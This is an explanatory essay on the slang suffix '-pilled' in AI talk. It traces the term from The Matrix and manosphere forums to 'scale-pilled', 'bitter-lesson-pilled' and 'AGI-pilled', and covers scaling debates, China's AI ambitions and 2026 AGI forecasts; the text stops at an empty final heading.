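# The "-pilled" suffix in talk about AI: scale-pilled, AGI-pilled, doom-pilled

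## Where "-pilled" comes from and what it implies

The internet slang suffix *-pilled* turns the name of an idea, person or thing into an adjective for someone who has come round to it. It goes back to the red pill in the 1999 film *The Matrix* and reached general slang through men's-rights and far-right forums. It is now common in talk about artificial intelligence. In August 2025, Goldman (2025) noted in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, still called themselves "AGI-pilled". Some insiders use the phrase to mean believing that AGI is imminent, while others use it to mean believing only that AI models will keep improving. Someone could hold the second belief while thinking AGI is forty years off.

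AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Definitions still differ. Some researchers compare the machine with a competent person and others with the best expert in every field, while the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that AGI had arrived or practically arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

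People also attach the suffix to timelines, scaling and doom, as in "scale-pilled" and "doom-pilled." A person's timelines are an estimate of when AGI will arrive, ideally with a probability for each date. Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, more data and larger models. Doom here means human extinction or a permanent loss of control caused by AI. Another variant, "bitter-lesson-pilled," comes from "The Bitter Lesson," a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

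### The offer in the film

Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, has a nagging sense that something is wrong with the world. A rebel leader called Morpheus holds out two pills. If Neo takes the blue one, he will wake up in his own bed and believe whatever he likes. If he takes the red one, he will find out "how deep the rabbit hole goes". Morpheus warns him that there is no turning back and that the truth is all that is on offer. Neo swallows the red pill and wakes in a pod, where machines have been using his body as a battery while his mind lived in a computer simulation. (*Total Recall* had a red pill that would supposedly wake its taker as early as 1990, but there the man offering it may be lying. The slang follows *The Matrix*.)

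To describe a belief in these terms is to use what can be called the conversion framing, and it brings four implications along from the scene:

1. The truth is hidden. Neo could not have found it by looking around more carefully, because everything he could look at was part of the illusion.
2. The convert sees it in one step. There is no half dose, and Neo does not weigh any evidence.
3. There is no way back.
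4. Those who disagree are asleep. The people still inside the simulation have not looked at the facts and come to another view. They have never seen the facts at all.

Morpheus states the third of these more firmly than the plot supports. Another character, Cypher, also took the red pill, but he regrets it and makes a deal with the machines to return to the simulation and forget everything. The rest of the framing fits Neo's situation, because the simulation exists in the story and waking up in the pod proves it to him. Someone who borrows the pill for a political opinion implies the same certainty without comparable proof.

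### Men's-rights and far-right forums

The political use is older than the forum usually credited with it. In 2007 Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, published an essay against democracy that offered ten "red pills", theses meant to shake the reader's belief in liberal government. His traceable influence is on right-wing politics, though his blog may also have brought the phrase into the technology industry. An essay in The New Atlantis describes Yarvin's usage as much like the men's-rights one, since in both the redpilled person has broken free of the standard liberal story. It also describes a rival reading, in which the pill stands for leaving behind the division of people into two genders. Lilly Wachowski, one of the film's two directors, said in 2020 that a transgender story had been the original intention. That reading never produced nearly as large a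 vocabulary.

The vocabulary came from the "manosphere", a loose network of sites whose members believe that feminism has turned society against men. Its best-known red-pill forum was r/TheRedPill, which opened on the discussion site Reddit on 25 October 2012. Reddit quarantined the forum in September 2018, which kept it open but made it harder to find by accident. Copland (2020), in *Reddit quarantined*, found that the measure reduced engagement. *A new pill for every ill* (2025), by the linguist Ewelina Prażmo, incorrectly dates the forum to around 2013 or 2014 and calls it banned. The vocabulary is older than the forum, since the "black pill", which makes sense only to readers who already know the red one, appeared on a manosphere blog in November 2011.

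The red pill passed from the manosphere to the far right. *The Extremist Medicine Cabinet* (2019), a guide to this jargon by the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that monitors extremism, gives the term a wide range of senses. They range from a Democrat becoming a Republican, at the mild end, to someone coming to believe that Jews control the world. The guide also states the fourth implication when it says that, to the redpilled, "everyone else is bluepilled".

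For *Mountains of Evidence*, Marwick and Furl (2025) collected people's own stories of redpilling from 14 Reddit forums, the social network Gab and 129 far-right chat servers whose logs activists had leaked. They coded about seven million words line by line. Most of the stories show a slower conversion than the one in the film. A user born in 2002 listed separate red pills on feminism, leftism and mainstream conservatism, taken over several years. Another joined in with antisemitic jokes for fun until "it stopped being a meme". Books, which take time to read, came up as a cause more often than friends, family or online celebrities. Plenty of people did describe a single moment, however. One supporter of Donald Trump wrote that a person needs to hear the evidence once "and bam, process is done".

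People do leave, and one of the forums in the sample, r/exredpill, is a support group for those who have.

These are stories told to an audience, and the study did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show how long conversion really takes. It does give a good reason why believers would prefer stories of sudden conversion. If one fact can convert a listener on the spot, that fact must be overwhelming, and a belief that an outsider would see as prejudice then looks like the result of research. On these forums, "a redpill" can even mean the fact itself. One Gab user recommended a website that showed a new one with every click.

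### The black pill and the white pill

Like the red pill, the black pill stands for a revelation, but it offers no remedy. Know Your Meme's *Black Pill / Blackpilled*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of memes, traces the term to a comment that somecalled Paragon left on the blog Dalrock on 24 November 2011. Paragon wrote that taking the black pill meant accepting that there are "no personal solutions to systemic problems". The ADL guide also credits Paragon in 2011, but puts the first use on another blog, Omega Virgin Revolt. The Dalrock version is more likely because it has an exact date and a later post could explain the mix-up. Three days after Paragon's comment, a post on Omega Virgin Revolt announced "The Black Pill" as the blog's new name and credited Paragon with inventing the term.

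The difference between the two pills is clearest among incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. A redpilled incel thinks the odds are against him but that exercise or surgery might improve them, while a blackpilled one thinks his genes rule out any improvement. On the extreme right, the black pill is likewise the view that the system is too far gone to change. The ADL guide calls the incels' red pill "almost optimistic" by comparison, and links the black one to giving up, suicide and admiration of mass murderers. Whether people think they can do anything about a bad truth matters again for "doom-pilled".

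People don't seem to agree on what the white pill, supposedly the cheerful counterpart, means. In the ADL guide, it is optimism about one's own movement, which encourages people to keep fighting for it. In the manosphere usage that Prażmo describes, it is closer to stoicism, in which a man accepts that things will not change, stops fighting, and tries to be happy anyway.

### How a noun became a suffix

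Prażmo gathered such coinages by hand between January 2022 and December 2023, from manosphere sites and from mainstream ones where the usage was starting to appear. Prażmo sampled opportunistically, searching where the words were likely to appear and keeping those that did. This is a sensible way to catch new words before dictionaries record them. It can show that a kind of word exists, but not how common it is or whether its use is growing.

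In rough outline, *red pill* began as an ordinary adjective and noun, then became a verb, *to redpill someone*, meaning to make a person face a harsher reality. Speakers next replaced *red*, at first only with other colours (*blackpill*, *pinkpill*, *purplepill*), then with nouns, and eventually with almost anything. By then *pill* had moved away from its meaning as a separate word, and some linguists use that kind of change to distinguish a suffix from half of a compound. English *-hood*, as in *childhood*, was also once a separate word. Prażmo was struck by the speed of the change, since such changes often take centuries and this one cannot be older than the film.

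Prażmo groups the resulting words into colours, animals, body parts and a large remainder. Each new word resembles some earlier one, but no single feature is common to all of them, and some pairs may have nothing in common. *Heightpill* still contains an awakening of sorts, since the man who takes it "realises" that women reject him for being short. *Hipspill* names a feature that incels look for in women and involves no awakening. *Breadpill* is easy to split into its parts, but its meaning is impossible to guess from them. It means a conversion to anarchism, after Peter Kropotkin's 1892 book *The Conquest of Bread*, although on the extreme right it can mean traditional Christian values.

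Linguists call this semantic bleaching, the loss of a word's original force as it spreads to new uses. *Hipspill* suggests that the bleaching was under way inside the manosphere and was not only caused by outsiders who found the jargon funny.

### Fish oil, homework and passwords

Outsiders applied the suffix much more widely. Kaitlyn Tiffany reported in *The Atlantic* in 2021 that people on Twitter were declaring themselves "fish oil–pilled", or pilled on red sauce, on Kansas, on cats sitting in gardens. Tiffany compared the suffix to the *-gate* that journalists take from Watergate and attach to every scandal, and thought it was nearing the point "where it means almost nothing at all". Prażmo agrees that people outside the manosphere mostly use the suffix to announce a sudden, absorbing interest, and that they mostly use it ironically, often at their own expense. That finding relies on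 Tiffany's article and not on a count, so "mostly" is an informed impression.

Some uses of "-pilled" no longer describe the sudden awakening in *The Matrix*. *So many ways to be -pilled*, by the blogger fritinancy, defines the suffix as "under the influence of" and quotes a New Yorker who had spent nine years getting "Baypilled" by the San Francisco Bay Area. It also quotes a *New York Times* reporter who explains that anyone who has played Monopoly has been "unwittingly George-pilled", because an admirer of the economist Henry George invented the game to spread his teachings. These players don't know they have been influenced, whereas the film's red pill shows people the truth. When the linguists' blog Language Log (2025) discussed such expressions, one commenter was "none the wiser" about what they meant.

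A word that has lost nearly all its meaning can still be useful, because listeners can learn something about the speaker from it. Adam Aleksic explains this in *Wordpilled Slangmaxxing*, a chapter of the book *Algospeak*. The forum 4chan, where much incel slang developed, had no user accounts and every post was anonymous, so regulars could prove they were regulars only by using the slang correctly. A word used this way is a shibboleth. It works whatever the speaker believes, and it kept working far from 4chan. As a teenager, Aleksic belonged to a group chat about university applications that incels kept invading. The members moved elsewhere and spent the next four years calling each other "studypilled" as a private joke. In January 2024 a similar joke appeared on TikTok, about a "walkpilled cardiomaxxer" stuck in car-bound Arizona. AI people are another group that uses slang this way, and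 Goldman describes "AGI-pilled" as "insider slang".

A white nationalist who says he is redpilled means all four implications: the media have hidden the truth, he has seen it, he cannot unsee it, and the rest of the country has yet to see it. The suffix has lost these implications in "studypilled", which a student might use just to say that they are absorbed in studying for now.

The serious and joking uses of "-pilled" sound alike. Waite (2023), in *Based and redpilled*, reported on FBI documents that list "red pill" among the terms of violent extremists at a time when people were also using it as a joke. The FBI acknowledged that the terms warrant action only in combination with certain behaviour, so the word alone does not identify an extremist. Irony is not a reliable sign either, as shown by the user whose antisemitic joking "stopped being a meme". Misreading the AI terms usually matters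 less, but the difficulty is the same. An AGI-pilled executive is making a claim about the future, unlike someone who is fish oil-pilled, and a listener has to work out from the rest of the conversation whether the executive also means that this is a hidden truth the public has failed to see.

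## "Scale-pilled" and "bitter-lesson-pilled": belief in computing power

The term "bitter-lesson-pilled" refers to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues in less than two pages that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have ended up far ahead of methods that rely on what people know about the problem. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

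Sutton's argument depends on the falling price of computation. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge, such as an expert's sense of a good chess position. Over a few years, though, far more computing power becomes available, and the added knowledge tends to complicate the program in ways that make the extra power harder to use. Sutton doesn't think adding knowledge has to conflict with using more computation, but in practice it does, because work on one takes time from the other and researchers grow attached to whichever they have worked on.

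He gives four examples:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of chess protested that people don't play that way.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later, and this time learning from games that the program played against itself mattered as well.
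- **Speech recognition.** In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges and simple shapes. Modern neural networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, and a few similar assumptions.

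The vision example is less clear-cut than the others. The methods that won had less built-in knowledge, but they still had some, since convolution is itself a piece of human knowledge about pictures.

Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the most successful method relies so little on the researchers' own understanding. He argues that building in knowledge always helps at first and is satisfying, but progress later stalls and the breakthrough comes from methods that use more computing power. He therefore wants researchers to build in only general methods, mainly search and learning, and let the program make its own discoveries.

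### The scaling hypothesis

It is unclear who coined "scale-pilled", but the belief behind it can be traced. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, or 117 times as many as its predecessor. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern took its success as support for the old and unpopular idea that simple learning methods produce intelligence at a large enough scale. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that once developers have a design that scales, they can get more sophisticated behaviour just by training bigger networks. Gwern attributed a weaker form to DeepMind, whose researchers expected each part of the mind to need the right algorithms and wanted to use computing power to help find them and scale them up.

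Predicting text could lead to intelligence because tiny improvements in prediction may require large gains in ability. A model first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar, and each step greatly reduces its loss, the measure of how badly it predicts. The remaining errors are rarer and harder to fix. Gwern's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she", not "he", likes sweet things. Always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, lowers a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Following a story about a dozen schemers at dinner takes much more understanding and may also lower the loss only slightly. Gwern had thought this idea sounded like a magic trick until GPT-3 seemed to show it working.

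Gwern described OpenAI as betting that it knew "an important truth which is a secret". That resembles the hidden truth in *The Matrix*, except that OpenAI had published its scaling results, and its rivals mostly didn't believe the trend would continue. Gwern's own change of mind was gradual. Gwern was highly sceptical in 2004, found the hypothesis more plausible every year from 2010, and conceded in 2020 that "I was wrong and they were right".

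The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, complained that everyone else seemed either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough. The post splits the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. More computing power and data will keep reducing loss.
2. This could continue until only the true randomness in text is left.
3. A model that had learned every other pattern would have a large share of all human abilities.
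4. Models get smarter fast enough along the way to matter.

Nostalgebraist accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. The argument is urgent if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times more computing power, but irrelevant in practice if the multiplier has a hundred zeros. The evidence from GPT-3 looked weak. On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3, given a handful of examples, did about as well as a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task, so perhaps the small models already had the abilities.

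The accompanying forecast, that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and little would come of it, turned out wrong. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity have accompanied falling loss. The four steps are still useful because they show how someone could accept most of the case for scaling and still reject its conclusion, a position the label "scale-pilled" leaves out. Some of the steps are also easier to test than others. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) argues that experiments could refute the claim that errors fall predictably with computing power. In its view, the claim that new abilities will then emerge is not falsifiable, because it doesn't predict exactly which abilities will emerge or when.

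### A test for methods

People also apply the suffix to methods. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* on 1 October 2025 that Sutton's essay had become "a bit of biblical text" among people who work on leading language models. He reported that researchers routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from added computation, and use the answer as a proxy for whether the idea will work or is even worth pursuing. The phrase has also spread to investors. Sonya Huang told Sutton in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that it may be the phrase she hears most in meetings.

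*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run with 100,000 times more computation four times as efficient. A researcher who tried the design only on the small run might drop it. Asking whether it is bitter-lesson-pilled directs attention to how its benefit changes with scale. Handwritten grammar rules might show the reverse pattern, helping a small model a lot but a large one not at all.

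This usage keeps little of the red-pill scene, since a training method has no illusions to lose and can pass the test to a degree. Raykar (2025), a software engineer, writes of "a spectrum to the bitter lesson", with language models further along it than other general-purpose designs. However, researchers who use the quick test to decide what to try may reject a good idea without running the experiment that would have shown its worth.

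### Sutton's doubts about language models

Researchers who use the test generally assume that language models pass it, but Sutton is less sure. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked to him that, from Sutton's perspective, language models are "not 'bitter lesson'-pilled". Sutton gave a more mixed answer, saying that they clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models the next example of a method that relies on human knowledge and loses out.

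One of Sutton's reasons is that people wrote the training text and there is only so much of it. Another is that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal acts and finds out what happens. If someone replies to the model in an unexpected way, the model doesn't adjust. He also thinks the model has no real goal, and so no standard for judging whether a reply is right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the reward provides that standard.

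Patel asked why developers couldn't begin with a language model and then add reinforcement learning, since models had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is different from learning how the physical world behaves. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice it always has been. His explanation, which he called speculation, was that researchers become psychologically locked into the human-knowledge approach.

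About a week later, Patel continued the argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), which treats imitation and reinforcement learning as continuous with each other. It compares human text to fossil fuel, a finite supply that may still get the field to its next source of energy.

Karpathy took a position between them. He agreed that people are involved at every stage, from the training text to the engineers who choose the mix of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that nobody has a clean algorithm that learns from experience alone. But he doubted that the two usual examples, AlphaZero and animals, prove that one is possible. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go with no human examples, but Go is a small, closed world. A newborn zebra is running within a few dozen minutes, so most of that ability must come from evolution. Karpathy called training on internet text "our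 crappy evolution", a practical substitute for that head start. He concluded that language models are perhaps "practically" bitter-lesson-pilled, though not in the ideal sense, and attached "double digit percent uncertainty" to his views.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, announced in *Game over for pure LLMs* that Sutton, "the patron saint of scaling", had "gotten off the bus". But Sutton had probably never shared the belief that enthusiasts attached to his "bitter lesson". In his 2019 essay, he already called for agents that make discoveries rather than contain ours. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they show what computation can do but may also show how human knowledge eventually holds a system back.

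### Two readings of one lesson

Part of the confusion comes from the lesson itself. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a soft reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a hard one, that "scale is all you need". Rogers doubts that many researchers in language processing seriously hold the hard reading, and thinks language models may not even support the soft one. Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the people who build a system, so his lesson doesn't cover the human knowledge in its training data. That knowledge matters for language models because people have to write the texts they train on, whereas a Go program can generate an unlimited number of games.

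A company may train a language model on human text and then tune it with rewards designed by its engineers. On the soft reading, the first stage looks like a win for computation, because the model beats programs with hand-coded grammar rules without being given any itself. This holds only if "human knowledge" means what the builders put in by hand. If the text counts too, the model depends on an enormous amount of human knowledge, and the historical pattern suggests that a future rival needing less would beat it. The tuning stage looks less like a win for computation, because engineers decide which tasks to set and what counts as success. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel. The model learns by trial and error inside each environment, but people chose the skills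 one at a time.

The hard reading fits the first stage of training, since bigger models with more text do predict better, but it implies that the second stage shouldn't be necessary. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss after training on text but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A defender of the hard reading can answer that companies scale up reinforcement learning too. But Beren, a machine-learning blogger, points out that since GPT-3 the industry has used "scaling" for parameters, computing power, data, reinforcement learning and the time a model spends reasoning, while clear scaling laws exist only for how well models predict text from a fixed source. If more of anything counts as scale, it is difficult to imagine a result that would prove the hard reading wrong.

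Two engineers could therefore both call themselves bitter-lesson-pilled and disagree about how to spend the same budget. One has given up on handwritten rules and would hire people to write better training examples. The other would buy a larger computer, because they think it will make those people unnecessary.

### A conversion in an afternoon

Some people describe their belief in scaling as a conversion. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) writes that "every engineer must walk the road to Damascus in their own time", referring to the biblical story of Paul's sudden conversion. Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing clever structures for computer-vision networks. In early 2021 a simple system beat them because its makers had used far more computation to train it. He walked around University Parks in shock for an afternoon and left with "the annoying zeal of a convert".

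Of the four implications of the red-pill scene, the single step fits best, although Albanie, unlike Neo, was responding to evidence. He knew the problem well and could compare the two approaches on it. The hidden truth fits badly, because the roboticist Hans Moravec had already made the case for raw computing power in a 1976 essay, which Albanie found when he returned to his desk. Researchers had neglected the essay, but nobody had concealed it. The idea that there is no way back is also doubtful. Albanie calls himself a "card-carrying believer", but a result changed his mind once and another could do so again. The idea that everyone else is asleep doesn't quite fit his sceptical colleagues, who had looked at earlier systems, found them unimpressive, and quietly begun using newer ones in 2025 when these could fix their code. The account is also comic and was written nearly five years after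 the event, so it may make what happened that afternoon seem neater than it was.

### The dispute in 2026

By 2026 few people in the argument denied that scaling improves models, but they disagreed about whether it would be enough. In mid-2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. Some prominent researchers were nevertheless pursuing other approaches. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had raised over $1 billion for a company working on world models, systems that learn how actions lead to consequences. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, had raised a similar sum to build systems that learn without imitating human data. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and said research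 would again matter more, "just with big computers".

In November, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covered a long-running Stanford study that had concluded scaling was hitting limits. The following month, Lorica described internal measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic in which loss had remained a remarkably good guide to progress. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because better prediction can keep bringing new abilities even as it becomes harder to achieve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation, but saw a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas were still missing.

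## "AGI-pilled": belief that AGI is near

"AGI-pilled" usually implies at least a rough date for AGI, whereas a person can be sure that scaling works and have no idea when it will produce AGI. The most careful definition is in a footnote to *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, a 2025 essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. The footnote defines being AGI-pilled as believing that AI could in principle surpass people in essentially every relevant kind of thinking, and that such AI is "likely to emerge within years rather than decades". It adds that this belief justifies large-scale investment in building such AI, and it describes OpenAI and Anthropic as AGI-pilled.

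That makes three claims: AGI is possible, it is near, and it deserves a lot of money. The footnote presents the third as a consequence of the first two, but it follows only with extra assumptions, such as that the systems will do what their builders want. Some people accept the forecast and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They are more confident about the date than many executives who call themselves AGI-pilled, but they call for companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced models, because they think nobody is on track to make an AI researcher of that kind safe.

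Conversely, a government might spend billions on chips for its factories or its army without having any view about AGI. This matters for the question in ChinaTalk's title, since much of the evidence there is about money.

### Is China AGI-pilled?

The essay presents a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. They argue about what China wants, leaving aside whether it could succeed.

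Part of the dispute is over a translation. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI or the more mundane "general-purpose AI". The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI at the time, so the leaders must at least have discussed human-level machines. The Skeptic points to an article that the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, ran a couple of months later to explain the announcement. It contrasted specialised AI with systems that can do several tasks, and did not mention machines that outthink people. The Believer cites a February 2025 article in the same newspaper, in which Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote of a transition "from weak AI to strong AI". The Skeptic responds that when the bureaucracy acted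 on the Politburo's phrase, the industry ministry listed AGI as a funding area alongside the metaverse, and the projects it described aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips.

The Skeptic argues that Chinese AI spending looks much smaller when it is divided by year and compared with American spending. The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, which is $28 billion a year, spread over everything from robots to new materials. Stargate, the American data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year. Alibaba promised $52.4 billion over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Believer replies that Alibaba promised more than its total capital spending over the previous decade, and that its chief executive calls AGI the company's "ultimate goal".

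They also disagree about why China had no clusters of 100,000 chips, the size that American companies were building. The Believer blames US export controls. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them across small sites that were often underused. In the Skeptic's view, China lacked investors who believed in AGI enough to gather the chips in one place.

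ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy, because it found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. I think that judgment is right for early 2025, although the chip argument is weaker than it sounds.

Scattered chips show that nobody had acted on a belief in AGI at that scale, but people could still have held that belief. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said that "our destination is AGI" and complained that Chinese investors wanted a quick return.

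The essay concedes that its own question treats China as a single mind, when founders, officials and investors want different things. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes that before asking how AGI-pilled China is, people should ask what they mean by AGI and "who do you mean by China?" Qian's main evidence is "Way to AGI", a Chinese wiki that had drawn more than two million visitors by September 2025. Among its hundreds of documents, Qian found two that dealt with AGI as a concept, both by the same author. Most of the rest explained how to build simple chatbots and make money from them. Shanghai also has an "AGI Bar", which advertises itself as "all about bubbles". Anyone who measured China's enthusiasm for AGI by counting mentions of the term would include all of this.

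The picture had changed only slightly by July 2026, when Xi gave his most substantial speech on AI yet, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast recorded that week, host Jordan Schneider said that Chinese policy documents still treat AI as a normal technology, something to make cheap and export. He thought longer timelines also explained why Beijing was willing to go without American chips while its own industry caught up. But he added that this view might be three months away from being "spectacularly wrong", and that he didn't doubt the government could change course if a model frightened it.

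Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese labs define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. A lab could pursue that goal for decades without being AGI-pilled in ChinaTalk's sense.

The Believer could now cite some new evidence. Huawei used the conference to show a system that links 8,192 chips into something like one giant computer, and state funds have bought into DeepSeek. Xi also said AI must always remain under human control, and the Believer argued in 2025 that nobody worries about catastrophic AI without believing in transformative AI. However, Graylin and colleagues found that regulators were still mainly concerned with politically sensitive content. Liang also put 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's funding round of about 50 billion to keep control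 of the company, so DeepSeek doesn't look much like a state project to build AGI.

### A judgement of people

In San Francisco, "AGI-pilled" can also be a compliment. On 13 June 2026 roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that people there use it for anyone who reasons well about the future, and called it a proxy for "human capital", the economist's term for a person's skills and knowledge. One person replied that they had never heard it used that way. Another objected that the format implies that disagreement reflects badly on you.

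People in San Francisco still used the older sense. In *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on jasmi.news, the local writer Jasmine Sun describes asking friends to introduce her to the "most AGI-pilled person you know". She defines the AGI-pilled as people who think we will soon build machines more cognitively capable than ourselves. She calls AGI a "shibboleth", and thinks the term works better as a sign of faith and group membership than as a technical milestone. She writes that her friends were "converting", while she had only "updated" and wouldn't yet call herself a believer.

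Still, roon may have a point. If the evidence for fast progress is good, people who follow it closely will tend to expect AGI sooner than people who don't, so the belief will be a rough sign of attention. Events in early 2026 gave this some support, because people who had expected faster progress were closer to the truth. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, admitted that forecasts made in January already felt much too conservative.

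But Cotra's case also shows the problem with the proxy. Using "AGI-pilled" to mean "good at thinking about the future" treats agreement as skill. Cotra's January forecast was too cautious, but it included a central estimate and a range, and Cotra published the correction ten months before the deadline. An employer who wants people who reason well about the future should want someone like that. The employer would learn much less from a candidate who says AGI is two years away because everyone at their last company said so. A company that hires for agreement will soon find that its clever employees all agree about AGI. It may take that as further evidence, and sceptics then appear unaware of reality, as in the red-pill scene.

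### What the label does to a probability

Suppose people count as AGI-pilled if they give AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Ana says 45%, Ben says 55% and Chloe says 95%. Ben and Chloe get the label and Ana doesn't, even though Ben's estimate is much closer to Ana's than to Chloe's. Ana and Ben could probably agree on how much to save for retirement, while Chloe might see no reason to save.

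The label also distorts how people change their minds. Suppose Dan thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and then sees a result that is three times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Picture 100 possible worlds, with AGI near in 20 of them. If the result turns up in 60% of those 20 worlds and in 20% of the other 80, it turns up in 12 and 16 worlds, or 28 in total. Dan has seen the result, so he is in one of those 28 worlds. AGI is near in 12 of them, which makes the chance about 43%.

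The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. Dan's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, which is again 43%. A second, independent result of the same strength would make the odds 9 to 4, or about 69%. An equally strong result in the other direction would then take him back to 43%.

Dan more than doubles his probability after the first result, but under the 50% rule he still isn't AGI-pilled. The second result takes him past 50%, so his friends see a conversion, although it was no stronger than the first. Ana would need evidence only about one and a half times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't to reach Ben's 55%. Ben would need evidence about 15 times as likely to reach Chloe's 95%, but only Ana's move would change who counts as AGI-pilled.

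### Forecasts in 2026

Real forecasts contain more than a probability and a date. In January, Cotra estimated that the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would fall below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. Someone could accept this forecast and still be unsure what it implies for AGI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, regularly publishes revisions to its timelines. Instead of a single milestone called AGI, it uses milestones such as the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and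 Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

The November revision was much bigger and concerned a later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the authors thought it likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

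The largest reason for the revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's earlier model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November, so a big revision was reasonable. But the revision depends heavily on one uncertain number, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's results also varied by method. One version of its model gave a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from how much faster AI company staff say they work gave mid-2028.

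All these people would probably count as AGI-pilled in both August and November, even though their forecasts moved most during those three months.

### A lost bet

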